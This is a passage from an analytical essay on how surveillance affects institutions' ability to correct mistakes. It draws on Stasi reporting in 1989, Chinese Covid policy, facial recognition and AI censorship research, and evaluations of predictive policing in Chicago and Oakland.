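The Stasi's central evaluation group compiled secret reports for the party and government. Münkel (2024), in *Herbst '89 im Blick der Stasi*, counts 239 domestic reports from 1989. Honecker received 50 of them before he lost power in October, and his handwritten marks show that he took note of them. Yet the Politburo's minutes for that year refer directly to Stasi reports at only one meeting, where members discussed the opposition's plans for the local elections in May. The 1988 minutes contain four such references. The reports may have had more influence than this suggests, because the Politburo also discussed many other events covered in the reports, and Mielke briefed Honecker in private.

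Of the 1989 reports, 57 dealt with the opposition and 35 with the churches, where many critics met. Only six dealt with the economy and four with the environment. Leaders could therefore learn a great deal about who was organising and what they planned, but much less about the conditions that had made people angry.

The analysts gave two incompatible explanations for the anger. They blamed Western media and the "class enemy" for stirring people up, but they also wrote that East Germans were tired of shortages, travel restrictions and the party's control of the news, which is close to what historians now believe. Münkel found the first explanation mostly in reports on particular events, which went to the leadership. She found the second mostly in reports on the public mood, which usually stayed at the top of the Stasi, so the leaders who could act on the better explanation were less likely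 to see it.

This changed in October, though unevenly. On the 10th the analysts wrote a long report on the huge demonstrations in Leipzig, Dresden and Magdeburg, where protesters expected the state to begin the dialogue it had announced. The analysts had meant the report for Politburo members, but their chief, Werner Irmler, kept it inside the ministry. Three days later eight Politburo members received a report on New Forum, the best known of the new opposition groups. This report contained sharp criticism of the leadership's hesitation and a demand for serious talks with the opposition.

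On 16 October Mielke sent Egon Krenz, Honecker's challenger, a report on the loss of trust in the leadership and the danger of spontaneous strikes. Its distribution list included only the Stasi's own leaders. The Politburo forced Honecker out the next day, and Stasi-Mediathek interprets Mielke's decision to send the report as a way to strengthen Krenz's position. Accurate information could evidently reach senior politicians quickly when someone powerful needed it against a rival.

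Krenz then received every report that the group wrote for readers outside the ministry. On 30 October the analysts advised him against indiscriminately suppressing New Forum. On 6 November he could read that people thought the old leadership had lost their trust for good and doubted that the party even wanted reform. His government held meetings with the public, but Münkel describes them as staged events where officials mostly repeated the usual phrases. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. Münkel concludes that the leadership did not fail for lack of information from the secret police.

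Early detection didn't save the regime either. In May the Stasi had correctly described the opposition as fairly small, and it had informers in all the main groups. It proposed sending trained loyalists to the groups' events to outnumber the critics. Within a few weeks that autumn, the movement grew far beyond the groups the Stasi had infiltrated and included many party members.

### What the informers cost

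Surveillance may also weaken people's ability to correct mistakes later. Lichter and colleagues used a survey that followed East Germans from 1990 to 2010, wherever they moved, to study whether people from counties with more informers were still different long after the Stasi had gone. Like Steinert, they had to account for how the Stasi chose where to recruit, since it may have wanted more informers where people already distrusted the state.

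The researchers therefore compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. The Stasi's district offices decided for themselves how closely to watch their territory, whereas the districts had no power to make laws of their own. In simplified form, the model was

*Y = α + βS + controls + pair effect + province effect + error*

where *Y* is an outcome such as trust and *S* is the share of informers in the population of the person's 1989 county. The pair effect confines the comparison to the two neighbours, and the province effect allows for older cultural differences.

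One of the two neighbouring counties might still have had more informers because of something specific to that county. To deal with this, the study used an instrumental variable, a measure that predicts the number of informers but should have no other connection with the outcome. The measure was the average share of informers in the *other* counties of the same district. Suppose this average is 0.5 per cent on one side of the border and 0.3 per cent on the other. The method estimates the effect of spying only from the part of the difference in informers between the neighbours that these averages predict, so a county's own troublesome history shouldn't affect the result.

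One standard deviation more spying meant about 0.14 percentage points more informers, against an average of 0.38 per cent. It reduced trust in strangers by 0.098 of a standard deviation and reciprocal behaviour, a measure of cooperation, by 0.183. Monthly income was 84 euros lower, and people spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed, or about five extra days a year. ZEW's *Stasi Spying Victims Have Social and Economic Disadvantages*, a press release from one of the researchers' institutes, gives five days a month, apparently by mistake. Intended turnout fell by 4.5 percentage points, and political interest and engagement also fell. People gave these answers more than a decade after the Stasi had disappeared, so fear of it can't directly explain them. The journal version, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), reaches the same conclusions.

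One weakness of the method is that district borders add little variation in the share of informers. Neighbouring counties in different districts differed by 0.149 percentage points, compared with 0.121 for neighbours in the same district. Some other difference between whole districts could also explain the results, though the researchers found no significant differences between the neighbours in industry, population or pre-war voting. Lower trust may not explain all of the lost income, because the Stasi also kept some critics out of university. Siegloch, one of the researchers, says in the ZEW release that the Stasi alone can't explain the gap between East and West, and that its effects are shrinking with each generation.

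AI monitoring might damage trust between acquaintances less than the Stasi's informers did. East Germans had reason to suspect their friends because a friend could be an informer, whereas software can read a message without recruiting its recipient. People might still stop writing frankly to one another, or lose trust in the state that reads their messages. Telephone tapping is a closer precedent for AI monitoring than informers are, but the estimates from East Germany can't separate the effects of the two. They measure the effect of the Stasi as a whole, and methods other than informing also varied by district. Magdeburg, for example, had 8 per cent of the population but 17 per cent of the telephone conversations that the Stasi tapped.

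## China: automated control of unrest and the reversal of zero-Covid

The Chinese government has much better tools for finding objectors than the Stasi had, but it still had to publicly reverse two decisions during the Covid-19 pandemic. The first concerned a doctor's warning. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist at Wuhan Central Hospital, told former classmates in a private chat group that seven people linked to a local seafood market had SARS, which had killed hundreds of people in China in 2002 and 2003. He had seen a laboratory report that Ai Fen, the head of the hospital's emergency department, had sent to a colleague. Screenshots of his message spread within hours. On 1 January 2020 the Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours, and the hospital reprimanded Ai the next day. On 3 January Li signed a letter at a police station stating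 that his false comments had severely disrupted social order. He answered its questions about whether he could stop and whether he understood by writing "I can" and "I understand".

The government confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, and it closed off Wuhan three days later. On 28 January an article from the Supreme People's Court suggested that the public might have been better off if it had believed the "rumour" and started wearing masks. Li caught the virus and died on 7 February. On 19 March the National Supervisory Commission, which investigates officials, called the reprimand improper, and the Wuhan police withdrew it and apologised to his family.

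Li was partly wrong, because the disease was new. Silencing him didn't hide the outbreak from officials, since Wuhan's health commission had announced 27 cases on 31 December and stated that it had found no clear evidence of spread between people. But every other doctor in the city now knew the risk of talking about patients, at a time when doctors' observations were the best check on the commission's statement. Nobody can know how much sooner Wuhan would have acted if doctors had spoken freely.

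Police did not need AI to find Li, because the screenshots showed his name. The eventual correction was single-loop in Argyris's sense, because the commission faulted how one police station had handled Li but left the rules on punishing rumours unchanged.

### Why zero-Covid ended

The second and much larger reversal was of zero-Covid, the policy of stamping out every outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. The policy kept deaths very low for two years. A phone app called the Health Code showed each person as green, yellow or red, which determined whether they could travel or enter a building. In 2022 customers of several rural banks in Henan province couldn't withdraw their savings after a corruption scandal, and some set out to protest. Local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them travelling (Anastasopoulos and Lian, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, 2026).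 Disciplinary authorities in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, later counted 1,317 depositors with red codes and punished five officials. This early detection required only a list of depositors and control of a database that the state had built for another purpose, not a clever algorithm.

On 24 November 2022 a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that Covid barriers had trapped the victims. Protests began two days later and spread to many provincial capitals. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which expressed dissent without words that a censor could object to. On 7 December the government announced its broadest easing of Covid rules since the pandemic began. Meanwhile, police detained some protesters, and censors removed discussion of the protests.

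In explaining why zero-Covid ended, Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, gives more weight to money and to Omicron, a more infectious variant, than to the White Paper protests. Reported infections passed 4,000 a day in the week of 27 November despite the controls. Manufacturing had shrunk for four months in a row. Public spending on healthcare rose by nearly 18 per cent in 2022, and Pei attributes about 229 billion yuan ($33 billion) of it to enforcing zero-Covid. Local governments paid most of that while their income from land sales was collapsing. The Communist Party had also finished the October congress that gave Xi Jinping a third term, so a surge of infections could no longer spoil it. On 10 November, more than two weeks before the protests, the leadership had approved twenty measures that loosened the rules slightly.

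The timing also suggests that the protests contributed to the reversal. On 22 November the government's pandemic task force was still vowing that the policy wouldn't change, but on 30 November the vice premier in charge of it signalled a change. Pei infers from indirect evidence that Xi made the decision at an unannounced meeting on 27 November, the second day of protests. For example, a district party committee in Hangzhou soon afterwards discussed a leadership meeting without giving its date. Pei concludes that the protests were a secondary cause, which turned a gradual exit into an immediate one.

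Patricia Thornton, writing in the China Leadership Monitor (2023), agrees that the protests weren't the primary cause. In the South China Morning Post article *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing’s abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*, Deng Yuwen, a former deputy editor of a party newspaper, calls them a major political factor. The state news agency Xinhua has published a timeline that, according to The Spectator, dates the change to the meeting on 10 November. That date suits a party that doesn't want to appear to have given in to protesters. *The Collapse of Zero-COVID* attributes the final rush to local governments, which took Beijing's signals to mean the policy was over and reopened faster than Beijing intended. Pei's account fits the dates best. The protests probably brought forward a decision that the government would have had to take within months anyway.

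By then the government had already weakened its preparations for reopening by suppressing earlier, quieter objections. Health professionals had urged it to prepare, and Australia and New Zealand had given up zero-Covid in 2021. But in May 2022 Xi told the leadership to struggle against all speech that distorted, questioned or rejected the policy. After that, Pei argues, local officials could hardly stock up on fever medicine, add hospital beds or vaccinate more old people without seeming disloyal. When the restrictions ended, fever medicine ran short and patients overwhelmed the hospitals. A senior government epidemiologist estimated that 80 per cent of the population had caught the virus by the middle of January. The government reported nearly 60,000 deaths in hospital, which Pei thinks was only a fraction of the total. Omicron would have killed many people however China reopened, but officials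 who were free to discuss reopening could have vaccinated more of the elderly first.

### Facial recognition and local unrest

The best causal evidence on how AI affects unrest in China comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). They used a global news database to find 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and matched them with government contracts, including 28,023 in which police and other public-security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, public-security purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 of a standard deviation in the next quarter.

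Finding out whether the purchases worked was harder, because police buy most where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could make the technology look as if it caused unrest. So Beraja and colleagues turned to the weather, which affects whether people gather and which the police can't control. An algorithm searched 18 weather measures, such as thunder, rain and visibility, for combinations that predicted local unrest on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They used these predictions as an instrumental variable, like the informer numbers in the Stasi study, to confirm that unrest led to purchases. Then they asked whether weather that favours unrest had less effect where the police already owned more AI. In simplified form, the model was

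*U = aA + bW + c(W × A) + controls + error*

where *U* is unrest in a prefecture, *W* is how strongly the weather favoured unrest, and *A* is the stock of facial-recognition contracts that public-security agencies had signed by the previous quarter. Each is in standard deviations from its average. The estimate for *b* was 0.92 and for *c* it was −0.23. So where the police had an average stock of AI, a one-unit rise in *W* went with 0.92 units more unrest. Where their stock was one standard deviation higher, it went with only 0.69 units more, a reduction of a quarter. Police who had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras cut the effect by more than half, while cameras without AI made no detectable difference.

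Beraja and colleagues used a placebo test to check whether the result arose because the prefectures that bought AI were richer or better run. They repeated the analysis with AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. If good local government explained the result, this AI should also have predicted calm, but the estimate for *c* shrank to −0.04 and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Past unrest didn't explain the pattern either.

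The estimate is imprecise. In the basic version, *c* has a standard error of 0.12, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Although nobody controlled the weather, police forces chose whether to buy AI, and those that did may have changed their methods in other ways too. Beraja and colleagues also warn against concluding that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

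Some of the unrest that AI prevented would probably have provided useful information. The results for demands, which include calls for material aid, a change of policy or a change of leaders, were similar to those for protests and threats. So facial recognition seems to have reduced how often people publicly asked their local government to change something. The unrest data don't show whether officials had dealt with the complaints.

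Those data end in 2020, before the White Paper protests. A system that prevents a quarter of the extra unrest in one prefecture may do much less when people in many cities share a grievance and can see one another protesting. In Granovetter's model, people join a protest once enough others have joined, so news of protests elsewhere brings in people who would not have joined because of local turnout alone.

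### Which posts the censors removed

The Chinese state has also let people complain. In 2011 King, Pan and Roberts built a system that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before censors could read them, then repeatedly checked whether they were still online. Their paper, *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), compares two theories. One is that censors remove criticism of the state, its leaders and its policies. The other is that they remove posts about people acting together outside the government's control, whatever those posts say about the state.

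The researchers sorted posts into 85 topics and examined what happened when discussion of a topic surged. Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship, summarises the figures. When the surge concerned a protest or another collective event, the share of posts that censors removed rose by 27 percentage points on average. The share fell by 1 point for surges about a policy and by 4 points for those about other news. Censors removed about 80 per cent of posts on collective events, whether the writer supported or attacked the state, and about 10 per cent of posts on other topics. For example, Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* describes how posts about the artist Ai Weiwei and censorship of those posts rose sharply together after police arrested him in April 2011.

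This policy lets people notice a fault and say so, the first two steps of correction, but stops them from finding one another. Only officials can count how many people have made the same complaint. Some correction is still possible. King and colleagues cite researchers who argue that authoritarian governments may even welcome small protests on narrow issues, because these reveal which communities are discontented and let officials deal with them. A corrupt county official has reason to worry under such a system. But citizens have little power to force a correction that the leadership doesn't want, much as the Stasi's confidential sources could only report faults.

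Later work complicates the finding. In *The Political Economy of Social Media in China*, Qin, Stromberg and Wu found millions of posts about protests and strikes among 13.2 billion published on the microblogging platform Weibo between 2009 and 2013. These posts helped predict such events. Both results may be right, since King and colleagues excluded microblogs and censors may have removed many posts while missing many others. *Dilemma of Criticism* quotes a rival theory from a 2014 study, that the party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy.

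The two Covid episodes fit that rival theory better. Li wasn't asking anybody to gather, and Xi's May 2022 instruction targeted criticism itself. China's leaders could therefore withdraw the tolerance that King and colleagues measured in 2011 when a policy mattered enough to them, and uncorrected mistakes do the most damage in such policies.

### What censorship software fails to learn

Software that detects forbidden posts has to learn from examples, which repression makes scarce. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) reports that 90.4 per cent of 523 Chinese social media users acknowledged censoring themselves to some degree. Others use coded language. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls the resulting shortage of examples the authoritarian data problem. The shortage hardly matters in quiet times, because few people are writing the kind of post that the software would miss. In a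 crisis, people stop hiding what they think, and their posts contain language that was absent from the software's training examples.

Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that AI censorship became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises. According to Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Yang used 10 million Weibo posts and a Chinese social media company's real model for scoring how politically sensitive each post was. Training on more posts from the same censored platforms improved the model only negligibly. Training on Chinese speakers' Twitter posts on similar subjects, which didn't face the same censorship, made it significantly more accurate, so free speech abroad can help a government censor its own citizens.

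How much imported text helps is in dispute. Law (2026), a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, argues in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that it is only partly useful, because people inside China use puns and slang that outsiders don't. Law therefore advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly, so that censors can't learn the puns and slang from their posts. Farrell also expects conversation abroad to differ from what people in China would say if they were free to.

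The data problem gives new forms of dissent some time to spread before censors catch up, as the blank sheets of paper did. But it also misleads rulers who rely on the same software to judge public opinion. They will see calm because people hide their discontent, as Kuran explained, and a precise score may make them more confident that the calm is real.

Large language models have probably made the problem smaller. Their developers train them on text from all over the world, which already provides the remedy that worked in Yang's experiment. They can also use context, so a model that reads the caption, the place and the date might recognize a blank sheet of paper as a protest, which a list of banned words can't do. Yang argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better algorithms, more computing power and more data won't be enough. Repeating his experiment with current models would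 show how much of the problem remains.

Censored text also affects models elsewhere, as Yang and Roberts warned in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023). In an audit using 6,051 prompts about 37 countries, reported by Fortune (2026), four American models tended to describe countries with little press freedom more favourably when asked in the country's main language than in English. A citizen who uses a foreign chatbot to check the official account may therefore get an answer that partly repeats it.

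### Whether better AI removes the false alarms

Anastasopoulos and Lian think AI has a more basic limit. Any detection system needs an alert threshold, the score above which it flags a person, post or place. Lowering the threshold catches more real opponents but also flags more people who aren't opponents (false positives), and raising it does the reverse. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this tradeoff "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". They expect governments to tighten control until innocent people become angry, and then loosen it abruptly.

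The dilemma is worst when the base rate, the share of the population that the system is really looking for, is very low. If *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of real targets that the system flags and *f* the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake, then

*share of flags that are correct = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)*

Take a city of 1,000,000 people with 10 real targets, and a system that is 99 per cent accurate on both groups. It finds all or nearly all of the targets, but it also flags 1 per cent of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. Only about one flag in a thousand is correct. The picture changes if the system makes fewer mistakes about innocent people:

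| Innocent people flagged by mistake | False positives | Targets found, on average | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 | 9.9 | 91% |

Better AI might reduce *f*, even though no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events, as Anastasopoulos and Lian write. A police force that can't investigate 10,000 people can easily investigate 100. It could also use a cheap program to pick out the 10,000 and an AI agent to read everything they have written. At the one to four dollars per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid to identify forum users, this would cost $10,000 to $40,000. If the second check wrongly kept only 1 per cent of the innocent people, about 100 would remain. More would remain if both programs made the same mistakes, for example because both misread the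 same joke.

Two of their other arguments hold up better. People change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, so its accuracy last year is a poor guide to its accuracy now. Local officials also adjust the numbers to please their superiors, hiding incidents when Beijing wants calm and inflating threats when it wants vigilance. A related problem is that *f* itself is hard to measure. When police question someone who then does nothing, they can record either a false alarm or a prevented protest, and they have a reason to choose the latter because it looks better.

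Zero-Covid is weak evidence for the dilemma, although Anastasopoulos and Lian use it as their main example. Lockdowns applied to whole districts, so the anger they caused was not about a system mistaking loyal citizens for opponents. The health code did quarantine some people by mistake. But the Henan officials used it to stop bank customers who might protest, and they appear to have flagged the people they were targeting. Their superiors punished them for misusing the system, not for setting its threshold badly.

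A more accurate system can make it harder for a society to correct its mistakes. Suppose the ten targets are doctors who have noticed that their patients are infecting one another. With the least accurate system in the table, police also have about 10,000 other people to question. They may never get to some of the doctors, and the whole city would learn from so many pointless visits that something was going on. With the most accurate system, police visit the doctors and perhaps one other person, and hardly anybody hears about it. Steinert found that the Stasi imprisoned fewer people where it had more spies per monitored person, which is consistent with this. False positives are a good reason to protect bystanders from these systems, but fixing them would not help a critic whom the system has identified correctly.

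### Language models in censorship and policing

King and colleagues found that in 2011 censors read most posts by hand, and that a single website might employ as many as 1,000 of them. *The party's AI*, a study by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, concludes that AI now does much of this work and can delete banned material within seconds. From more than 100 job advertisements for content censors, the researchers found that companies still needed people for cultural and political judgement, but expected this need to shrink. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell their censorship systems to smaller firms, so a local forum that once relied on a few overworked moderators can now buy one. This removes some of the gaps through which an early complaint could spread.

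Automated censorship can also be hard to notice. In September 2025 a microphone picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law describes a WeChat user who joked about the conversation to a colleague. The message appeared on the sender's computer, disappeared from his phone and never reached the colleague. Li's classmates, by contrast, received his warning in 2019. Someone whose message vanishes may think the other person saw it and didn't care.

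Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in a separate paper also titled *AI-tocracy*, tested a censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company sells. Its decisions differed notably from those of human censors. The researchers judged that its main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale, which is more useful for early detection than for deciding whether a particular post should stay up. According to leaked documents that Law cites, Chinese surveillance technology sold abroad uses AI to flag users or traffic as suspicious, and human analysts review the alerts and adjust the sensitivity. Law considers it unclear whether AI has made public security much cheaper. A Taiwanese institute put China's public security spending in 2019 at 1,331.7 billion yuan, more than the official military budget.

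Police, courts and prisons are also adopting AI. According to Ryan and colleagues, Beijing is pressing courts to use it to recommend judgements and sentences as well as to draft paperwork, which could make it harder for defence lawyers to appeal. Someone whom one system flags as a risk may then face another system's recommendation in court, with few chances for anyone to check whether the first flag was right.

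The government is also funding language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Its stated aim is to monitor and control what people say in those languages in text, audio and video. Commercial models handle these languages poorly because the market is small. Until now, their speakers have had a little privacy because too little software and too few censors could read the languages.

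## Predictive policing: systems that create their own evidence

Police in democracies also use software to act early, though mostly against crime rather than opinion. Predictive policing takes two main forms. Place-based software marks small areas where crime seems likely so that officers can patrol them. Person-based software scores people on their risk of committing a crime or becoming a victim of one.

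Although neither kind looks for dissent, both are relevant because they are the best-studied attempts by democratic institutions to act before harm occurs. Outsiders can also compare the forecasts with the burglaries and shootings that followed, and see whether the police notice when their systems are wrong. In the American cases, outsiders found most of the errors, and it took them years.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

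The Chicago Police Department started scoring people in 2012 and received $3.8 million in federal grants for the work, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). It wanted its Strategic Subject List to identify people likely to shoot someone or be shot, so that police could step in first.

Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the model. For each person, the first version used arrest records to count how many people arrested with them later became homicide victims, and how many victims had been arrested with one of their co-arrestees. Recent links counted for more. In March 2013, the police department sent its district commanders a list of 426 people.

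In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated this pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. They watched 48 presentations in which commanders accounted for their work, and nobody mentioned the list in more than two thirds of them. Commanders had no specific instructions about the people on the list. Most asked their officers to contact those people, with little guidance on what to say.

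The department wouldn't choose people for the list at random, which would have made the evaluation easy. But headquarters had left off some people with high scores, partly because a few districts had so many of them. The RAND team could therefore compare listed people with similar people who weren't listed. It started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim, and gave the most weight to those who resembled the listed people in age, arrests, risk score and other respects. After weighting, the comparison group was worth about 273 people. The results for the following year were:

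| Outcome | Listed people compared with similar people (1 = no difference) | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | No |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | No |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 | No |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | Yes |

The list didn't measurably protect anybody, but police were nearly three times as likely to arrest a listed person for a shooting as someone in the matched group. This estimate rests on very few arrests, nine among listed people and five in the matched group. Officers recorded more contact with listed people, but the extra contact didn't explain the arrests. The police told the researchers that they looked through the list for suspects after a shooting.

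Saunders and colleagues thought this might have improved justice by catching more of the people responsible. It could also make the list seem more accurate than it was. If detectives start with the list, they will solve a larger share of the shootings committed by people on it than of those committed by others, and the list will then appear from arrest records to have identified the dangerous people. Later versions of the model counted arrests for violence and weapons offences, so an arrest that resulted from using the list could raise the person's score. The RAND data can't show how often this happened.

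The evaluation also shows how easily the department could have claimed a success. Homicides fell by about four a month after the list came out. But when the researchers repeated the analysis as if the list had come out in one of the six months before, they found falls at least as large, so the decline had begun before the list came out.

The predictions were better than guesswork. The 426 people on the list died by homicide at more than 200 times the rate of Chicagoans without a criminal record. But 423 of them survived the year, and only three of the city's 405 homicide victims were on the list. A government searching a large city for a few opponents faces the same base-rate problem.

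### Who found the faults, and how

The department replied that the RAND study was out of date, as Miles Bryan reported for the radio station WBEZ in *CPD’s ‘Heat List’ Should Be More Transparent, Police Researcher Says*. By then the department was using version 5 of the model. The model's developers had reported that 29 per cent of the top 400 people on a newer version became involved in gun violence within 18 months. That would be a large improvement in prediction, but it doesn't show that listing people prevented any shootings. The inspector general later found that neither RAND nor the department had evaluated versions 2 to 5. A department that replaces its model faster than anybody can test it can dismiss every evaluation as out of date.

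The Chicago Sun-Times obtained a version of the list after a long legal fight. Associated Press' *Chicago police department defends use of watch list* (2017) reports that the database had grown to nearly 400,000 people, and that 20 of the 153 people with the highest risk had never been arrested for a gun crime or a violent crime. The police replied that gang membership, drug arrests and having been a victim also predict shootings. That is reasonable, but they refused to say how much each factor counted, so people with high scores had no way to check them. Nonprofit Quarterly reported that the newspaper and three journalists went back to court to get the algorithm itself.

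After the data were made public, Posadas (2017) found in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?* that age explained about 89 per cent of the variation in scores, so the model was mostly ranking people from youngest to oldest. The police had said that people came to their attention at a score of 250, and 287,404 people scored above that. Posadas also counted 133,474 people with no arrest, but the inspector general states that everyone with a score had at least one arrest in the previous four years. The released file may have left out some arrests.

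The inspector general could question officials and see internal data, and found problems that nobody could have detected from outside:

- The department hadn't updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. Posadas, writing in the middle of this period, had understood that they changed every day.
- One district commander thought that about 95 per cent of the people with scores were gang members or associates. The department had identified 16 per cent as gang members.
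- The model counted arrests even when prosecutors had dropped the charges or a court had acquitted the person. Someone whom officers had warned because of a high score could face harsher charges after a later arrest.
- Senior staff said that no outside agency could see the scores, but the sheriff's office had access, and the mayor's office and prosecutors sometimes received them.
- A driver arrested for speeding could have a score, while a gunshot victim with no arrests couldn't, because the police had no identification number for such victims.

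That last fault matters most for the list's original purpose, because the department wanted to protect future victims but could score only people it had already arrested.

The department told the inspector general in August 2019 that it would end the programme. The federal grant ran out on 30 September, and the department shut the models down on 1 November, more than two months before the inspector general published the advisory. It had made no plan to pay for the work without the grant and didn't yet have its own copy of the algorithm, so funding probably mattered at least as much as evidence in the decision to close the programme. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, thought that years of criticism and a study showing that the models didn't work should have kept the police from ever using them.

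Unlike Kleine's analysts in East Germany, the outsiders in Chicago could publish their findings and sue for records. This was enough to establish what was wrong, but the department kept using the list for three years after RAND found no benefit from the pilot.

### How patrols shape the crime record

Place-based systems have a related problem, which researchers have analyzed in more detail. Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but by chance the police have recorded 11 crimes in A and 10 in B. Each day the software sends the only patrol to the district with the higher count. The patrol finds one crime there, and nobody records any crime in the other district.

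| Days | Recorded in A | Recorded in B | A's share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 10 | 52% |
| 10 | 21 | 10 | 68% |
| 100 | 111 | 10 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 1,011 | 10 | 99% |

A difference of one crime has grown to a thousand. Because the police find crime every day where the software predicted it, anyone who checks the forecasts against police records will conclude that the forecasts are excellent. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from.

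Real police forces don't send every patrol to one place, so *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) also studies a milder rule, which picks each patrol's district at random, in proportion to the districts' records. With records of 11 and 10, the patrol has an 11 in 21 chance of going to A. If the districts have equal crime, A's share no longer climbs to 99 per cent. It settles at a random level, usually between 30 and 75 per cent, and further patrols don't bring it closer to the correct 50.

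If the districts differ, the loop exaggerates the difference. Let *n* be the number of crimes on record in a district and *λ* the chance that a patrol there finds one. Then

*chance that the next recorded crime is in A = n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)*

This formula depends on both the true crime rates and the old records, because the records determine how often police patrol each area. Ensign and colleagues prove that if patrols find crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent of the time in B, B will eventually receive all the patrols.

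The drift towards B can be very slow, though. If both districts start with ten records and grow exactly as expected, B won't receive nine tenths of the patrols until the police have recorded hundreds of billions of crimes. The drift is much faster when the gap between the true crime rates is wider and when the software discards old records, as commercial programs do. The researchers ran a 1,000-day simulation of this kind using figures from two areas of Oakland, California. The patrols converged on the busier area, although the true rates justified sending it only 56.7 per cent of them.

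Reports from residents weaken the loop because they enter the record whether or not a patrol is nearby, but they didn't remove it in the simulations.

The researchers correct the record by giving less weight to crimes that police were likely to be there to see. Suppose 90 of 100 patrols go to A and 10 go to B, and each patrol finds one crime. The raw record is 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Dividing each district's count by the chance that a patrol was there gives 90 / 0.9 = 100 for A and 10 / 0.1 = 100 for B, which correctly shows the districts as equal. Ensign and colleagues get the same effect by discarding 90 per cent of the crimes patrols find in A and 10 per cent of those in B. A police force can discard these crimes before it enters the data, without changing the software.

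The correction needs some patrols in every district. If police always go to the district with the higher count, B never gets a patrol, and no weighting can recover crimes that nobody looked for. The correction also assumes that patrols in each district find crime in proportion to how much there is, and that residents report it in the same proportion. The researchers point to considerable evidence that reporting is uneven, and accept that their correction might then fail. Finally, a force has to know where its patrols went, and many apparently don't keep or won't release that information. *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), by the news organisation The Markup, reports that of the 38 police forces the organisation sent requests to, only one had supplied enough patrol data to analyse.

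### Oakland, Los Angeles and Plainfield

Kristian Lum and William Isaac gave the best-known demonstration of the loop in 2016. They used the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold place-based forecasts to American police. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, explains that the algorithm adapts a model of earthquakes and their aftershocks. It divides a city into small boxes and estimates the crime rate in box *n* at time *t* as

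*λ_n(t) = μ_n + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))*

Here *μ_n* is the box's usual rate of recorded crime, and the sum adds an amount for each past crime at time *t_i*. That amount fades as the crime gets older; *θ* sets its size, and *ω* sets how fast it fades.

Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's algorithm on Oakland's records of drug crime and compared its forecasts with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on census data and a national health survey. They found that police following the forecasts would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. The algorithm doesn't use data on race, as PredPol has pointed out in response to such criticism, but it can still produce this disparity if the records already reflect where police have looked. Isaac cites New York, where arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after the police changed their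 strategy.

The study was a simulation, and The Markup (2021) points out that it involved no actual PredPol predictions. PredPol didn't forecast drug crime either. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the study used drug crime because health surveys provide a second source to compare with police records. Critics also objected that people don't always take drugs at home. Lum thinks home addresses are a reasonable guide to where people take drugs, but adds that the feedback result doesn't depend on them. If officers find more crime in the places they visit and the algorithm learns from it, it will increasingly send them back to those places.

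Field trials in Los Angeles had more favourable results. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three police divisions received a daily map with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square. An algorithm of the kind PredPol uses chose the boxes on some days and a police analyst chose them on others, in random order, and the officers didn't know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports that with an average amount of patrolling, crime fell by 7.4 per cent on the algorithm's days and 3.5 per cent on the analysts' days. Only the fall on the algorithm's days was statistically significant, and the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better than the analysts. Saunders and colleagues note that developers of the software co-wrote the original study. They also cite another field experiment, from 2014,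 in which predictions didn't reduce property crime compared with ordinary mapping of hot spots.

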